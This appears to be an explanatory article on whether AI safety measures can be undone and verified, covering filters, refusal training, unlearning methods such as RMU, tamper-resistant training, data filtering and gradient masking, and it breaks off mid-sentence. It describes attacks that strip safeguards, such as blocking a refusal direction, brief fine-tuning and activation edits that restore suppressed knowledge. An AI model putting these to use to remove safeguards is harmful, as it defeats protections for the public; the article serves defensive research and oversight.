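# Reversible AI safety measures and how to verify that they stay in place

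## What it means for a safety measure to be reversible

A safety measure meant to stop an AI model from helping with something dangerous is reversible to the extent that someone can undo it and get that help back. Developers can change the model itself, add software around it, or adjust the settings that decide who gets which version, and people can undo measures of all three kinds. How hard this is varies widely. An engineer may be able to undo one measure by deleting a line of text, while undoing another may take a team with the model's files, suitable data and a lot of computing power.

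In a hypothetical case, a developer announces in March that its chatbot can no longer help anyone make a certain nerve agent. An official at the regulator asks the chatbot thirty questions about the agent, and it refuses them all. She then asks how anyone would know whether the announcement still holds in April. The developer may have retrained the model to try to remove its knowledge of the chemistry, added a filter that catches questions about nerve agents, or written a one-sentence instruction that an employee could delete the next day. She can't tell from the refusals which of these it did.

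### From training to an answer

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. In the long first stage, called pre-training, the developer's computers run text through the model, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Repeating this a vast number of times gives the model most of its knowledge. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it on much smaller sets of chosen examples, which teach it to answer questions politely and to refuse some of them. Anyone else who has a copy of the file can also fine-tune it for other purposes. The weights normally stay fixed after training, and running the model to produce an answer is called inference.

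*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, separates safeguards "baked into the model parameters" from external ones that act once the model is in use. Weight-level measures are the baked-in kind. A developer can leave dangerous texts out of the training data, train the model to refuse, or apply unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Any effect these measures have is stored in the model file, so every copy of the file includes it.

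External measures fall into two groups. Those in the first, inference-time measures, act while the system is processing a request. The best known is the classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system trained on examples to label requests or answers as allowed or harmful. One classifier can check the request before the model sees it, and another can check the answer before the user does. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, list other places to monitor: the hardware, the model's internal computations, and the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Users can sometimes see such a filter working. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how safety methods can serve censors, report that journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping, which was then replaced by a refusal.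 The model's weights could produce the answer, so presumably a filter on the output removed it.

Deployment configuration, the next layer out, consists of the settings that determine which model, filters and system instructions a given user gets. System instructions are text that the developer places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user, to tell the model what role to play and what to avoid. Two customers can therefore send the same question to the same weights and have different safeguards applied. The AI company Anthropic, for example, offers one underlying model under two names, with different safeguards.

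A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and a change to even one weight gives a different one. If the official in the invented case records the hash of the weights in March, she can check in April that the developer is showing her the same file. She can't tell from the hash what the model can do, or whether the developer is using that file to serve the public. Switching off a separate filter also leaves the hash of the weights unchanged, so the filters and settings need their own hashes.

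### Removal and suppression

Saying that a model "can no longer help" can mean either that the capability has been removed from its weights or that it has been suppressed, so that it is still there but does not show. A filter can only suppress a capability. *Position* (2026), a different paper under that heading, objects to loose use of the word "unlearning" and makes this point about measures that prevent disclosure without changing the weights. It describes them as external filters that remove nothing from the model.

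Retraining is the harder case because it changes the weights but may still change only what the model tends to write. The survey *SoK* (2025) sorts unlearning methods into removal-intended and suppression-intended ones, but a method's aim does not guarantee its outcome. Under the strict standard for removal, the model after unlearning should be equivalent to one trained from scratch without the material. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) calls only this "true forgetting". It ranks weakening the knowledge inside the model below that, and merely changing the model's outputs under ordinary questions lower still. None of the methods it reviews reaches true forgetting.

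Training a large model from scratch for comparison is too expensive, so researchers test unlearning by trying to restore the knowledge. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses this test to define reversibility. Let E₀ be the original model's score on the material it should forget, and Eᵣ its score after unlearning followed by a short round of fine-tuning, on no more data than the developer set out to erase. The forgetting was reversible if E₀ − Eᵣ is close to zero, and irreversible if the gap stays large. In one experiment, a model with six billion weights originally scored 78.9% on a set of scientific abstracts and computer code. One unlearning method lowered the score to between 66% and 71%, depending on how strongly it was applied. A single pass of fine-tuning on the same material raised it back to about 77%.

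Xu and colleagues found that performance improved after fine-tuning on the forgotten material and also, more slowly, after fine-tuning on related or unrelated data. Fine-tuning on the forgotten material might simply teach it again, but unrelated data can hardly do so, which suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights. They also found one case of forgetting that looked both targeted and irreversible, so suppression may not be inevitable.

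Models in which a capability has been suppressed rather than removed differ in how easily it returns. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) starts several unlearning methods from about the same score, 40% on a test of hazardous knowledge, and measures how quickly that knowledge returns under increasing pressure. It returned in every case, but at different rates, so the paper claims only "increased resistance to recovery". A test score on the day of the announcement would not have shown this difference, because it does not measure the data, computing, skill and access that someone needs to bring the capability back.

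### Who can undo it, at what cost, how fast, and with what trace

Whether someone can reverse a safety measure depends first on their access to it. If the nerve-agent filter runs on the developer's own servers, only someone with authority over those servers, or an insider abusing that authority, can switch it off. An outside user can try to evade the filter with an odd prompt, known as a jailbreak, but the filter stays in place for the next request. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can download them, fine-tune the model, and run it without the filter.

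Undoing a safety measure can take far less effort than putting it in place. Ball and Hackemann rate the computing that each type of intervention needs: very high for filtering the training data, moderate to high for later training, and negligible to moderate for controls at inference. These ratings are judgements about making a change and don't cover reversing it. Unlearning takes skill and some computing, yet Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed it.

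How fast a measure can be undone is a separate question from how much undoing it costs, since an inexpensive change can still take days. Speed also matters because periodic inspections can miss quick changes. If an engineer can turn a filter off on the second of the month and on again on the twentieth, a check on the first of every month will find nothing wrong. System instructions are about the fastest measure to change, because editing them requires no retraining. Ball and Hackemann trace abrupt shifts in the political tone of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, apparently to such edits. One edit told it to be more "politically incorrect", and antisemitic answers followed.

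Safety measures also differ in the trace their removal leaves. Fine-tuning a model produces a weights file with a new hash, so anyone with the old hash and access to the new file can detect the change. Deleting a filter leaves an entry in the developer's logs, if the developer keeps them, but outsiders see at most a change in behaviour, which can be hard to spot. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic decided, after criticism, to make visible a set of safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5 that concern the development of frontier language models. Earlier that year, developers had complained that the company had quietly made its coding tool, Claude Code, worse. Neither case involved the secret removal of a safeguard, but a developer that can add a safeguard without users noticing can also remove one without them noticing.

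### Why developers want measures they can undo

The most permanent measure is not always the best one. Classifiers miss some harmful requests (false negatives) and block some harmless ones (false positives), and a developer who wants fewer misses usually has to accept more wrongful blocks. Anthropic deliberately has its classifier block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin.

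Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with a very wide safety margin, diverting almost all biology questions to a less capable model, including those from people asking about their lab results. Dangerous questions can be hard to distinguish from legitimate ones. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom, for example, and a question from their laboratory could look much like one from a poisoner. Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the classifier and retrained it, and in August it reported that such diversions had fallen by about 85% in its own tests. If the company had instead removed biology knowledge from the model's weights, reversing the measure would have required teaching the model biology again.

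Being able to change a safeguard quickly also helps when it is too weak. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that by the end of the month the company had a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during routine coding. Some users also have a legitimate need for what a classifier blocks. A developer can turn it off for vetted defenders of computer networks and leave it on for everyone else, which is impossible if the model itself lacks the skill.

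Ball and Hackemann worry that a provider could adjust its controls whenever outsiders look closely, since it can add, alter or drop them without retraining. A regulator could still reasonably accept a safeguard that the developer can change in a minute, if she could count on finding out about any change.

### Four claims that sound alike

Back to the March announcement. The developer might mean any of the following:

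- We removed the capability from the model.
- We installed a safeguard.
- The safeguard ran on this request.
- The safeguard runs on every request, today and later.

People often confuse blocking a capability with removing it. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) suggests that the capability is gone, but the article describes guardrails that block cybersecurity tasks and reports that Anthropic is releasing the same model to others with some of those guardrails off.

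To support a claim that a capability has been removed, the developer needs evidence about the weights, and thirty refusals provide hardly any. Stronger evidence would come from a serious attempt to restore the capability by people who have the we file and may fine-tune it, if they record how much effort they spent before giving up. Their failure would show that recovery takes at least that much effort. A hash can tie the finding to that particular file. Since the file does not change, the finding should not expire merely because a month has passed, but someone may later invent a better way to recover the capability.

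An inspector has to examine the live system to show that a safeguard is installed, checking the filter, the settings that switch it on, and the products those settings cover. A developer can install a filter on its public chatbot but not on the service it sells to businesses, or set the filter to record harmful requests without blocking them. The inspector would also want to test whether the filter catches what it should.

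Showing that the safeguard ran on a given request requires a record linking the request and the answer to the weights, filter and settings in force at that moment. The developer's own log is such a record, but relying on it means trusting the developer. An attestation, which is a statement signed by the hardware, could require less of that trust. Notices to users help only partly. Anthropic tells Fable 5 users when a classifier has diverted their request, which is decent evidence that the classifier ran. But when a request goes through as normal, the user cannot tell whether the classifier allowed it or was switched off.

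The claim about every request is by far the broadest. It requires completeness, the assurance that a check covered every running copy of the model and not only the copies the developer chose to show. It also covers future requests, which an inspection can't check. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent audits of leading AI companies and warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions fail, with automated monitoring for configuration changes. They also define four levels of assurance and judge the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

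What the official needs to know about April depends on which safety measure the developer used in March. If the developer added a filter, she needs to know that every request in April went through it. If the developer removed the capability from the weights, she doesn't need the filter, but she does need to know that the model file in public use in April is the one tested in March, and that no older copy is also running.

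## Removing a capability from a trained model

### Refusal training

A developer who wants a trained model to stop helping with something dangerous usually starts with refusal training. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and fine-tunes the model until it writes the refusal. A common refinement, direct preference optimisation (DPO), pairs each request with both a refusal and a harmful answer, and trains the model to make the refusal more probable relative to the harmful answer. Developers usually mix in harmless requests with helpful answers, because otherwise the model may start refusing harmless requests too.

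Refusal training scores only what the model writes. A small change that steers the model towards "I can't help with that" is enough to score well, and the model can keep the chemistry knowledge it learned in pre-training.

A very small change to a language model's weights can remove most of its refusals of harmful requests. The model is a stack of layers, and for every word or word fragment in the text, each layer passes the next a long list of numbers called activations. Earlier research found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in these activations, roughly one pattern that grows stronger when a request looks harmful. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) edited a Llama model with eight billion weights to block that direction. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from 13% to 85% on one set and from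 5% to 97% on another. They tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any version worked, so a single version would do worse. The edit involved no further training, so the model must already have had what it needed to answer.

Developers can train a model to keep refusing even when someone blocks the refusal direction. Proud and Fram (2026) did this in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, using harmless questions about film directors. Their hardened models still refused at least 89% of the questions under that attack, while models with ordinary refusal training refused none. Fine-tuning defeated both kinds of training. Eight training steps, the fewest they tried, reduced refusals to 20% or less in all six models.

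### Unlearning, with RMU as the example

Unlearning targets what a model knows rather than its willingness to share it. The best-known method for removing dangerous knowledge is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has several thousand multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge but not hazardous itself. Each has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%.

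RMU needs two collections of text. The forget set resembles the material to remove, such as research papers on dangerous biology, and the retain set is ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison, trains a second copy, and picks one layer. Before training starts, a program draws a random direction u, which stays fixed throughout. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) specifies that the entries of u are random numbers between 0 and 1, scaled so that u has length 1.

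Training then minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over the texts:

L = ‖h′(x_f) − c·u‖² + α·‖h′(x_r) − h(x_r)‖²

Here h′ is the chosen layer's activations in the model being trained, h is the same layer's activations in the frozen original, x_f is a text from the forget set, and x_r is a text from the retain set. The first term is the squared distance between the new activations on forget text and the point c·u, where c sets the point's distance from the origin. Minimising this term moves the activations towards a pattern unrelated to the text. The second term is the squared distance between the new and original activations on retain text, so minimising it limits changes to how the model processes other text. The number α sets the weight of the second term.

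A toy example with two activations instead of thousands shows how the two terms trade off. Let u be (0.6, 0.8) and c be 10, so the target is (6, 8). If the activations on a forget text start at (3, −1), the first term is 3² + 9² = 90, and training pushes it toward zero. Suppose a training step that lowers this term also moves the activations on a Wikipedia article from (2, 1) to (2.5, 1). With α at 100, the second term rises by 100 × 0.5² = 25, so the step reduces the total loss only if it lowers the first term by more than 25.

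The layers above the chosen one receive much the same pattern for every dangerous question and can't build a sensible answer from it. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the activations as "scrambled", which is fair because the objective contains no term that erases a fact from the weights. The model also has to detect dangerous material to scramble the activations.

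Several variants change the target. An early version of Li and colleagues' method computed the direction by taking the activations for a prompt that calls the model a novice in a dangerous topic and subtracting those for a prompt that calls it an expert. An adaptive version of RMU scales the target to the size of the original activations, which differs from text to text. Other methods target the model's output instead of its activations. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training step to make the forget text less probable, and negative preference optimisation (NPO) lowers the probability of the unwanted answers relative to a reference model.

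Yoon, Jun and No (2026), who argue against loose use of the word "unlearning", classify RMU as obfuscation. They also point out that a low WMDP score measures suppression of a capability, since the benchmark doesn't compare the model with a retrained one.

With the early version of the method, Li and colleagues cut a seven-billion-weight model's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to what guessing would get. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The damage was concentrated in related subjects, and the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security along with the dangerous material.

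Newer methods try to reduce such damage by first locating the parts of the model that matter most for the capability. *Where, What, and How to Forget* lowered another model's average WMDP score from 62.1% to 38.9% while keeping 95.8% of its general performance. Gradient ascent on the whole model kept 87.4% at a similar level of forgetting.

### How quickly the knowledge came back

The first claims for unlearning were strong. The Center for AI Safety wrote on its project web page, *The WMDP Benchmark*, that unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether". Some evidence came from Li and colleagues, who ran an automated search for prompts that would extract an answer. The search succeeded against the original model in under 50 steps, but against the unlearned model it had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, about seven hours of computing. The experiment was small,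 covering one question from biology and one from cybersecurity.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) put RMU through a harder test and compared it with ordinary refusal training by DPO. They scored each model by the answer option it rated most probable, so that refusals could not hide its knowledge. The original model got 64.4% of the biology questions right, the RMU version 29.9% and the DPO version 27.9%. They then fine-tuned both versions on ten samples from the retain set, which by design excludes the hazardous material. The RMU model went back up to 61.6% and the DPO model to 57.0%, so unlearning was slightly easier to reverse than refusal training on this test. Like Xu and colleagues' result with unrelated data, the recovery suggests that nearly all of the knowledge had survived.

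They also raised the RMU model's score to 64.7% without changing any weights, by cancelling certain directions in its activations while it ran. They found these directions using the original model or a fine-tuned stand-in for it. Someone who has the original model, as the developer normally does, has no need to recover anything. Separately, they adapted the automated prompt search to RMU and raised the score to 53.9%, so the earlier search of this kind had failed partly because it was not adapted to RMU.

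### The November 2026 study

Proud and Fram, at the AI company Reflection, looked for a method that developers of open-weight models could use in practice. It had to work on a finished model after a test had flagged a dangerous capability, withstand fine-tuning and edits that block the refusal direction, and leave neighbouring skills intact, including those with both harmful and legitimate uses. They accept that no change to the weights can make recovering the capability impossible, since someone with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch. They aim instead to make recovery require as much computing power as possible.

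Their formal version of the goal is stricter than a single test score:

loss of other abilities ≤ ε, and max M_f(cast(a(θ))) ≤ τ

θ is the edited model's weights, a is any attack within a fixed budget, "cast" means rounding the weights to the precision in which people will run them, and M_f is the score on the target capability when questions come in format f. The maximum runs over all the attacks and formats. So the worst result has to stay below the threshold τ, and one successful attack in one question format is enough to fail.

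The tests used public models with 67 million to eight billion weights. Knowledge of geography, film directors, and the programming language Perl served as harmless stand-ins for dangerous capabilities. No method met all three requirements.

#### Facts the models could still recognise

Proud and Fram trained two copies of an eight-billion-parameter model to refuse geography questions, and to give a plausible but wrong place name if someone removed the refusals. Both copies refused all 159 test questions. The researchers then had a much smaller model suggest possible answers and asked the two copies whether each one was right. When the suggestions included the correct answer, the copies identified it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the untouched model.

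The condition about the list matters because, over all 159 facts, the defended models were right 83.7% of the time, while the small model's majority answer was right 85.2% of the time. An attacker would have learned nothing here that the small model couldn't supply. The researchers had also looked at some of these facts while planning the experiment. The result is decent evidence that the knowledge survived, but it does little to show that anyone could benefit from it.

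The same split was clearer with RMU. With the deepest edits, the models ranked the true completion first for only 47% to 60% of the facts, but when asked yes or no about each candidate, they identified the true answer every time in all eight runs. All 24 RMU set-ups in this experiment damaged other abilities more than Proud and Fram allowed.

#### The collapse of Perl

A skill such as programming is harder to measure than a fact, because a damaged model can still write code that looks right but doesn't run. Proud and Fram therefore ran the programs the model wrote for 33 Perl problems, with four attempts at each. They also tracked performance on two other programming languages, Python and Bash, and on general text, and set limits on how much each could fall.

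They first applied RMU to all 36 layers of the model at once. The model originally succeeded in 93.9% of attempts. Its success rate fell slowly to 45.5% by training step 367, then dropped to 11.4% over the next six steps. This was a single run, but another method, which pushes activations towards random noise, also caused a sharp drop within a single step in all eight of its runs.

With a decline like that, a developer has little room to stop after the target skill is gone but before related skills go too. Monitoring the probability that the model assigned to correct Perl code didn't help much, because the same probability corresponded to very different amounts of working code depending on the method. The researchers tried to stop five new all-layer runs at the right moment, but three damaged Bash beyond the limit before Perl had fallen far enough. In five further runs, they added Bash to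 the material to retain, but all five still damaged Bash first.

Narrow edits were easier to control. When RMU was confined to one layer, Perl skill declined gradually, and all five runs reached a point where the model had lost enough of it while its other skills were within limits. The researchers chose these stopping points afterwards, from saved copies. The removal did not last in any of the five models, as each recovered at least half of the lost skill after fine-tuning on eight examples.

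Proud and Fram also tried four methods of finding where a capability sits and removing only that. The method with the clearest numbers cut accuracy on film facts from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it harmed neighbouring film facts. Untargeted RMU cut accuracy by about 70 points, but they did not check the RMU edit for damage. Another method appeared to resist recovery, but so did some edits to randomly chosen parts of the model, so precise targeting may not have been the reason.

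These results come from small models and harmless stand-ins for dangerous skills, and every attack had a limited budget. A larger model might store a dangerous skill in a more separable way, although the study gives no particular reason to expect this. The study concludes that unlearning a finished model "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today".

### Edits that disappear when the model is saved

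Gentle edits can also be lost to rounding when a model is saved. Training usually keeps each weight in 32 bits, but developers often release the model in a 16-bit format called bf16 to save memory. Bf16 can represent far fewer values, so saving the model in this format rounds each weight to the nearest one available.

Proud and Fram use the example of a weight of about 0.0123. Between 0.0078125 and 0.015625, bf16 has 128 evenly spaced values, so the gap between neighbours is 0.0078125 ÷ 128, or about 0.000061. The nearest value to 0.0123 is 0.012329, and the next one up is 0.012390. If unlearning adds 0.00001 to the stored weight, the result is 0.012339. That is less than half a gap from the old value, so saving the model rounds the weight back to 0.012329. An edit ten times larger gives 0.012429, which rounds to 0.012451, so the edit survives and becomes slightly larger. In general, rounding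 erases an edit if it is smaller than roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight.

Saving a model at lower precision can undo part of the unlearning that a developer measured during training. In early runs with two unlearning methods, the fall in the probability of correct Perl code was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved 16-bit copies than in the 32-bit originals. Proud and Fram also cite earlier work in which compressing a model further, to 4 bits per weight, restored information that unlearning had suppressed.

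Rounding can also erase the effects of a gentle attack. In the gentlest recovery attempt on the Perl model, 82% of the regained skill disappeared when the model was run in 16 bits, with a wide margin of error (51% to 107%). Somewhat larger updates kept almost all of their gains, so rounding is no protection against recovery. An inspector also can't judge an edit by counting the weights that changed. When eight models fine-tuned to stop refusing were saved, rounding wiped out 37% to 41% of the changes, yet the number of harmful requests answered, out of 200, moved by eight at most. The 16-bit tests changed the arithmetic as well as the stored weights, so rounding may not explain the whole difference in any of these comparisons. An inspector therefore needs to test the exact file that people will run.

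### Training against simulated attacks

Since fine-tuning undoes these measures so easily, one idea is to include the attack in the training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built a method on it called tampering attack resistance (TAR). It starts from a model that already has some safeguard, such as unlearning. In each round, the program takes the current weights θ, fine-tunes a copy as an attacker would, and checks how harmful the copy has become. It then adjusts θ itself, so that the same attack would achieve less next time. The objective is

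minimise λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

where E is the average over a collection of simulated attacks. The first term, the tamper-resistance loss, is low if the model is still safe after an attack. The second keeps the model useful. It combines the usual error in predicting ordinary text with a penalty for moving the activations on that text away from where they were before TAR began, much like the second term in RMU. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. Working out exactly how a change in θ would alter the outcome of a whole attack is usually impractical, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift added to θ.

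The choice of the first loss mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by making the attacked model as uncertain as possible about the next word, which eventually hindered the attack along its entire length. When they instead maximized the attacker's training error, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the attack, and the attacker soon recovered. They tested the finished safeguards against up to 26 attacks, many of them absent from training, and reported resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, whereas earlier safeguards had failed after a handful.

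TAR was designed to resist only attackers who fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues later trained their own TAR models and tried the edit that blocks the refusal direction. It raised the share of harmful requests the models answered from 5% to 26% on one test set and from 4% to over 60% on another. The shares for the model without TAR were 85% and 97%, so the training did help against an attack it wasn't designed for. Kuo and colleagues attribute the remaining weakness to harmful knowledge from pre-training, which such safeguards leave in the model.

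### Scoring tamper resistance

A tamper-resistance score has to account for whether the model is still useful. Otherwise, a developer could score well by overwriting the weights with noise, which would remove the dangerous capabilities along with all the useful ones. Scoring the model only before and after an attack also misses how long it resisted. A model that stays safe for 400 steps of fine-tuning is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both are equally unsafe by the end of the attack.

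Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, deal with both problems by multiplying safety by capability throughout the attack and adding up the products:

TRI = ∫ Safety(t) · Capability(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

TRI stands for tamper resistance integral, and t counts the attacker's training steps up to a total T of 500. Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on three general tests. The researchers measure both every 100 steps. (The published scores lie between 0 and 1, so they are evidently averages over the attack and not raw sums.)

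Multiplying the safety and capability scores gives a low result when either score is low. A model that scores 0.9 on safety and 0.2 on capability gets 0.18, while one that scores 0.6 on both gets 0.36. Their averages are close, at 0.55 and 0.60. The scores also have to be multiplied at each step before the results are added up. Otherwise, a model that was safe but useless early on, and capable but dangerous later, could still earn a good score.

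TAR came last of eleven models on this measure. Its safety averaged 0.917 over the attack and its capability 0.144, for a final score of 0.145 in the ranking (the text gives 0.161, which is still last). A safety of 0.917 means that the model got about 8% of four-option questions right, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it probably often failed to give a valid answer. The best of the three defences in the comparison, which trains the model against disturbances to its activations, scored 0.321. A similar model without this defence scored 0.316. The difference of 0.005 means little, since changing one technical setting of the attack moved the undefended model's score by 0.022.

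*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) simulates the attacker more fully. It tested nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, searching 40 variants of each attack on each model for the most harmful result. Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing its answer is. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general ability. Without that rule, the search can select a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to be useful. One model's general score fell from 59% to 18% that way.

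For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74. Among models of seven or eight billion weights with no added defence, worst-case harmfulness was between 0.86 and 0.90. Even fine-tuning on harmless data, as a customer might do in good faith, made models more willing to answer harmful requests. TAR lowered worst-case harmfulness by 0.12 compared with the same model without it, one of the better results for a defence. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, against 0.45 for the undefended model. Eight percentage points of that gap came from failing to answer in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

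Those TAR weights came from the method's developers. Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences, including TAR, and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did better against a weakened attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, after the researchers tuned their settings. One reduced one model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Defences like these may therefore protect against careless or limited tampering.

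Model size doesn't seem to help. In preliminary tests, a model with 32 billion weights reached 0.88 and one with 70 billion reached 0.93. However, Hossain and colleagues tested only defences meant to keep a model refusing, not models that lack the dangerous knowledge because their developers filtered it out of the training data.

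## Keeping a capability out during training, or in a part that can be removed

### Filtering the training data

Refusal training, unlearning and TAR all start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material. A developer can instead remove that material from the pre-training text, so that the model never learns it. Finding it is hard because a pre-training collection contains hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read.

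In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data in two stages. They first had a language model list the key terms in the 24,453 biology documents of the WMDP forget set, and any training document with fewer than two of those terms passed without further checks. About 92% of documents passed this way. A small classifier then checked the rest and removed those it rated too close to dangerous biology. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

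They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). One learned from all the data and the others from filtered versions. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the main collection. On tests of common sense, reading comprehension and academic subjects outside biology, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

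A model can score far above chance on the WMDP biology questions without knowing any biology, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored no better than chance in the added format.

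The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on the WMDP forget set for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with existing post-training defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't raise the filtered models' scores, whereas in Łucki and colleagues' test, fine-tuning on ten harmless samples undid most of RMU's effect.

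O'Brien and colleagues are not sure that this is enough. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can easily run thousands more. They expect suitable text to be harder to obtain than computing power. Producing the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and that material is fairly harmless, so dangerous text might be even harder to assemble. They do not settle how good such a collection would have to be.

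Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the matching abstract with each question. The filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. A chatbot with web search could get dangerous details the same way, although a person who can find the paper could read it without the chatbot. Adding circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles activations on dangerous text much as RMU does, stopped the models from using the abstracts. When the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts, every combination of defences failed.

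A developer that runs the model on its own servers can make use of this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting the filtered model to a database of sensitive papers for trusted users only. The developer could then restore part of the capability for one customer, and withdraw it again, without retraining the model.

Filtering seems to suit precise facts that appear in few documents. In earlier studies, filtering out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can pick up a general tendency, such as rudeness or willingness to help with crime, without relying on any particular document.

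### When the labels are wrong

A dangerous passage can sit inside a harmless document, and a filter that works on whole documents must keep or remove both. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, labelled individual tokens for filtering instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, the model trained on token-filtered data predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models.

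Any filter still depends on how accurately it labels documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A less strict setting would remove less harmless text, but the model would learn from any hazardous text that got through.

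Their own method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), keeps the dangerous text in the training data and controls which weights learn from it. After each batch of text, the training program computes a gradient, a list of how far and in which direction to nudge each weight. Before training starts, the developer reserves a small slice of every layer for the dangerous subject. What happens next depends on the label:

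- On text labelled dangerous, the model uses all its weights to make predictions, but the program sets the gradient to zero everywhere outside the slice. Only the slice learns.
- On text that is confidently labelled harmless, the program sets the slice itself to zero, so the remaining weights learn to manage without it.
- On text without a confident label, training proceeds as usual and any weight can change.

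When training ends, the developer erases the slice by setting its weights to zero for good.

To test what happens when labels are missing, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the "dangerous" subject. They hid the label on a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens. After they erased the slice of weights meant to hold Spanish, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the weights. If they had filtered out the labelled Spanish instead, all of the unlabelled text would have leaked. Leakage was probably low because the labelled examples make the slice good at Spanish early on, and unlabelled Spanish then changes the slice more than it changes other weights. Measurements of the gradients fit this explanation.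 Leakage also fell as models grew, but the largest model in this test had only 64 million weights.

In a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and erased its knowledge of biology. Restoring that knowledge to the level of an ordinary model took 350 steps of fine-tuning, compared with 325 to 350 for models trained on filtered data and 50 for RMU. The method also slightly reduced the model's general knowledge, to the level of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less compute.

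A developer might also want to keep the version with the slice intact for trusted users. In the standard set-up, that version was poor at biology too, about as good as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computing. When Shilov and colleagues let more of the shared weights learn from biology text, the figure rose to 70%. After erasure it was 12%, compared with about 5% for filtering. The better the full version was at biology, the more biology remained after they erased the slice.

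### How GRAM works

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) introduces gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method for getting several usable versions of a model from one training run.

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, a sub-network that processes each token separately and is thought to store much of the model's factual knowledge. GRAM treats this block as the core and adds several much smaller blocks beside it, called modules, with one module per sensitive subject in every layer. In the main experiment, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The output of the enlarged layer is

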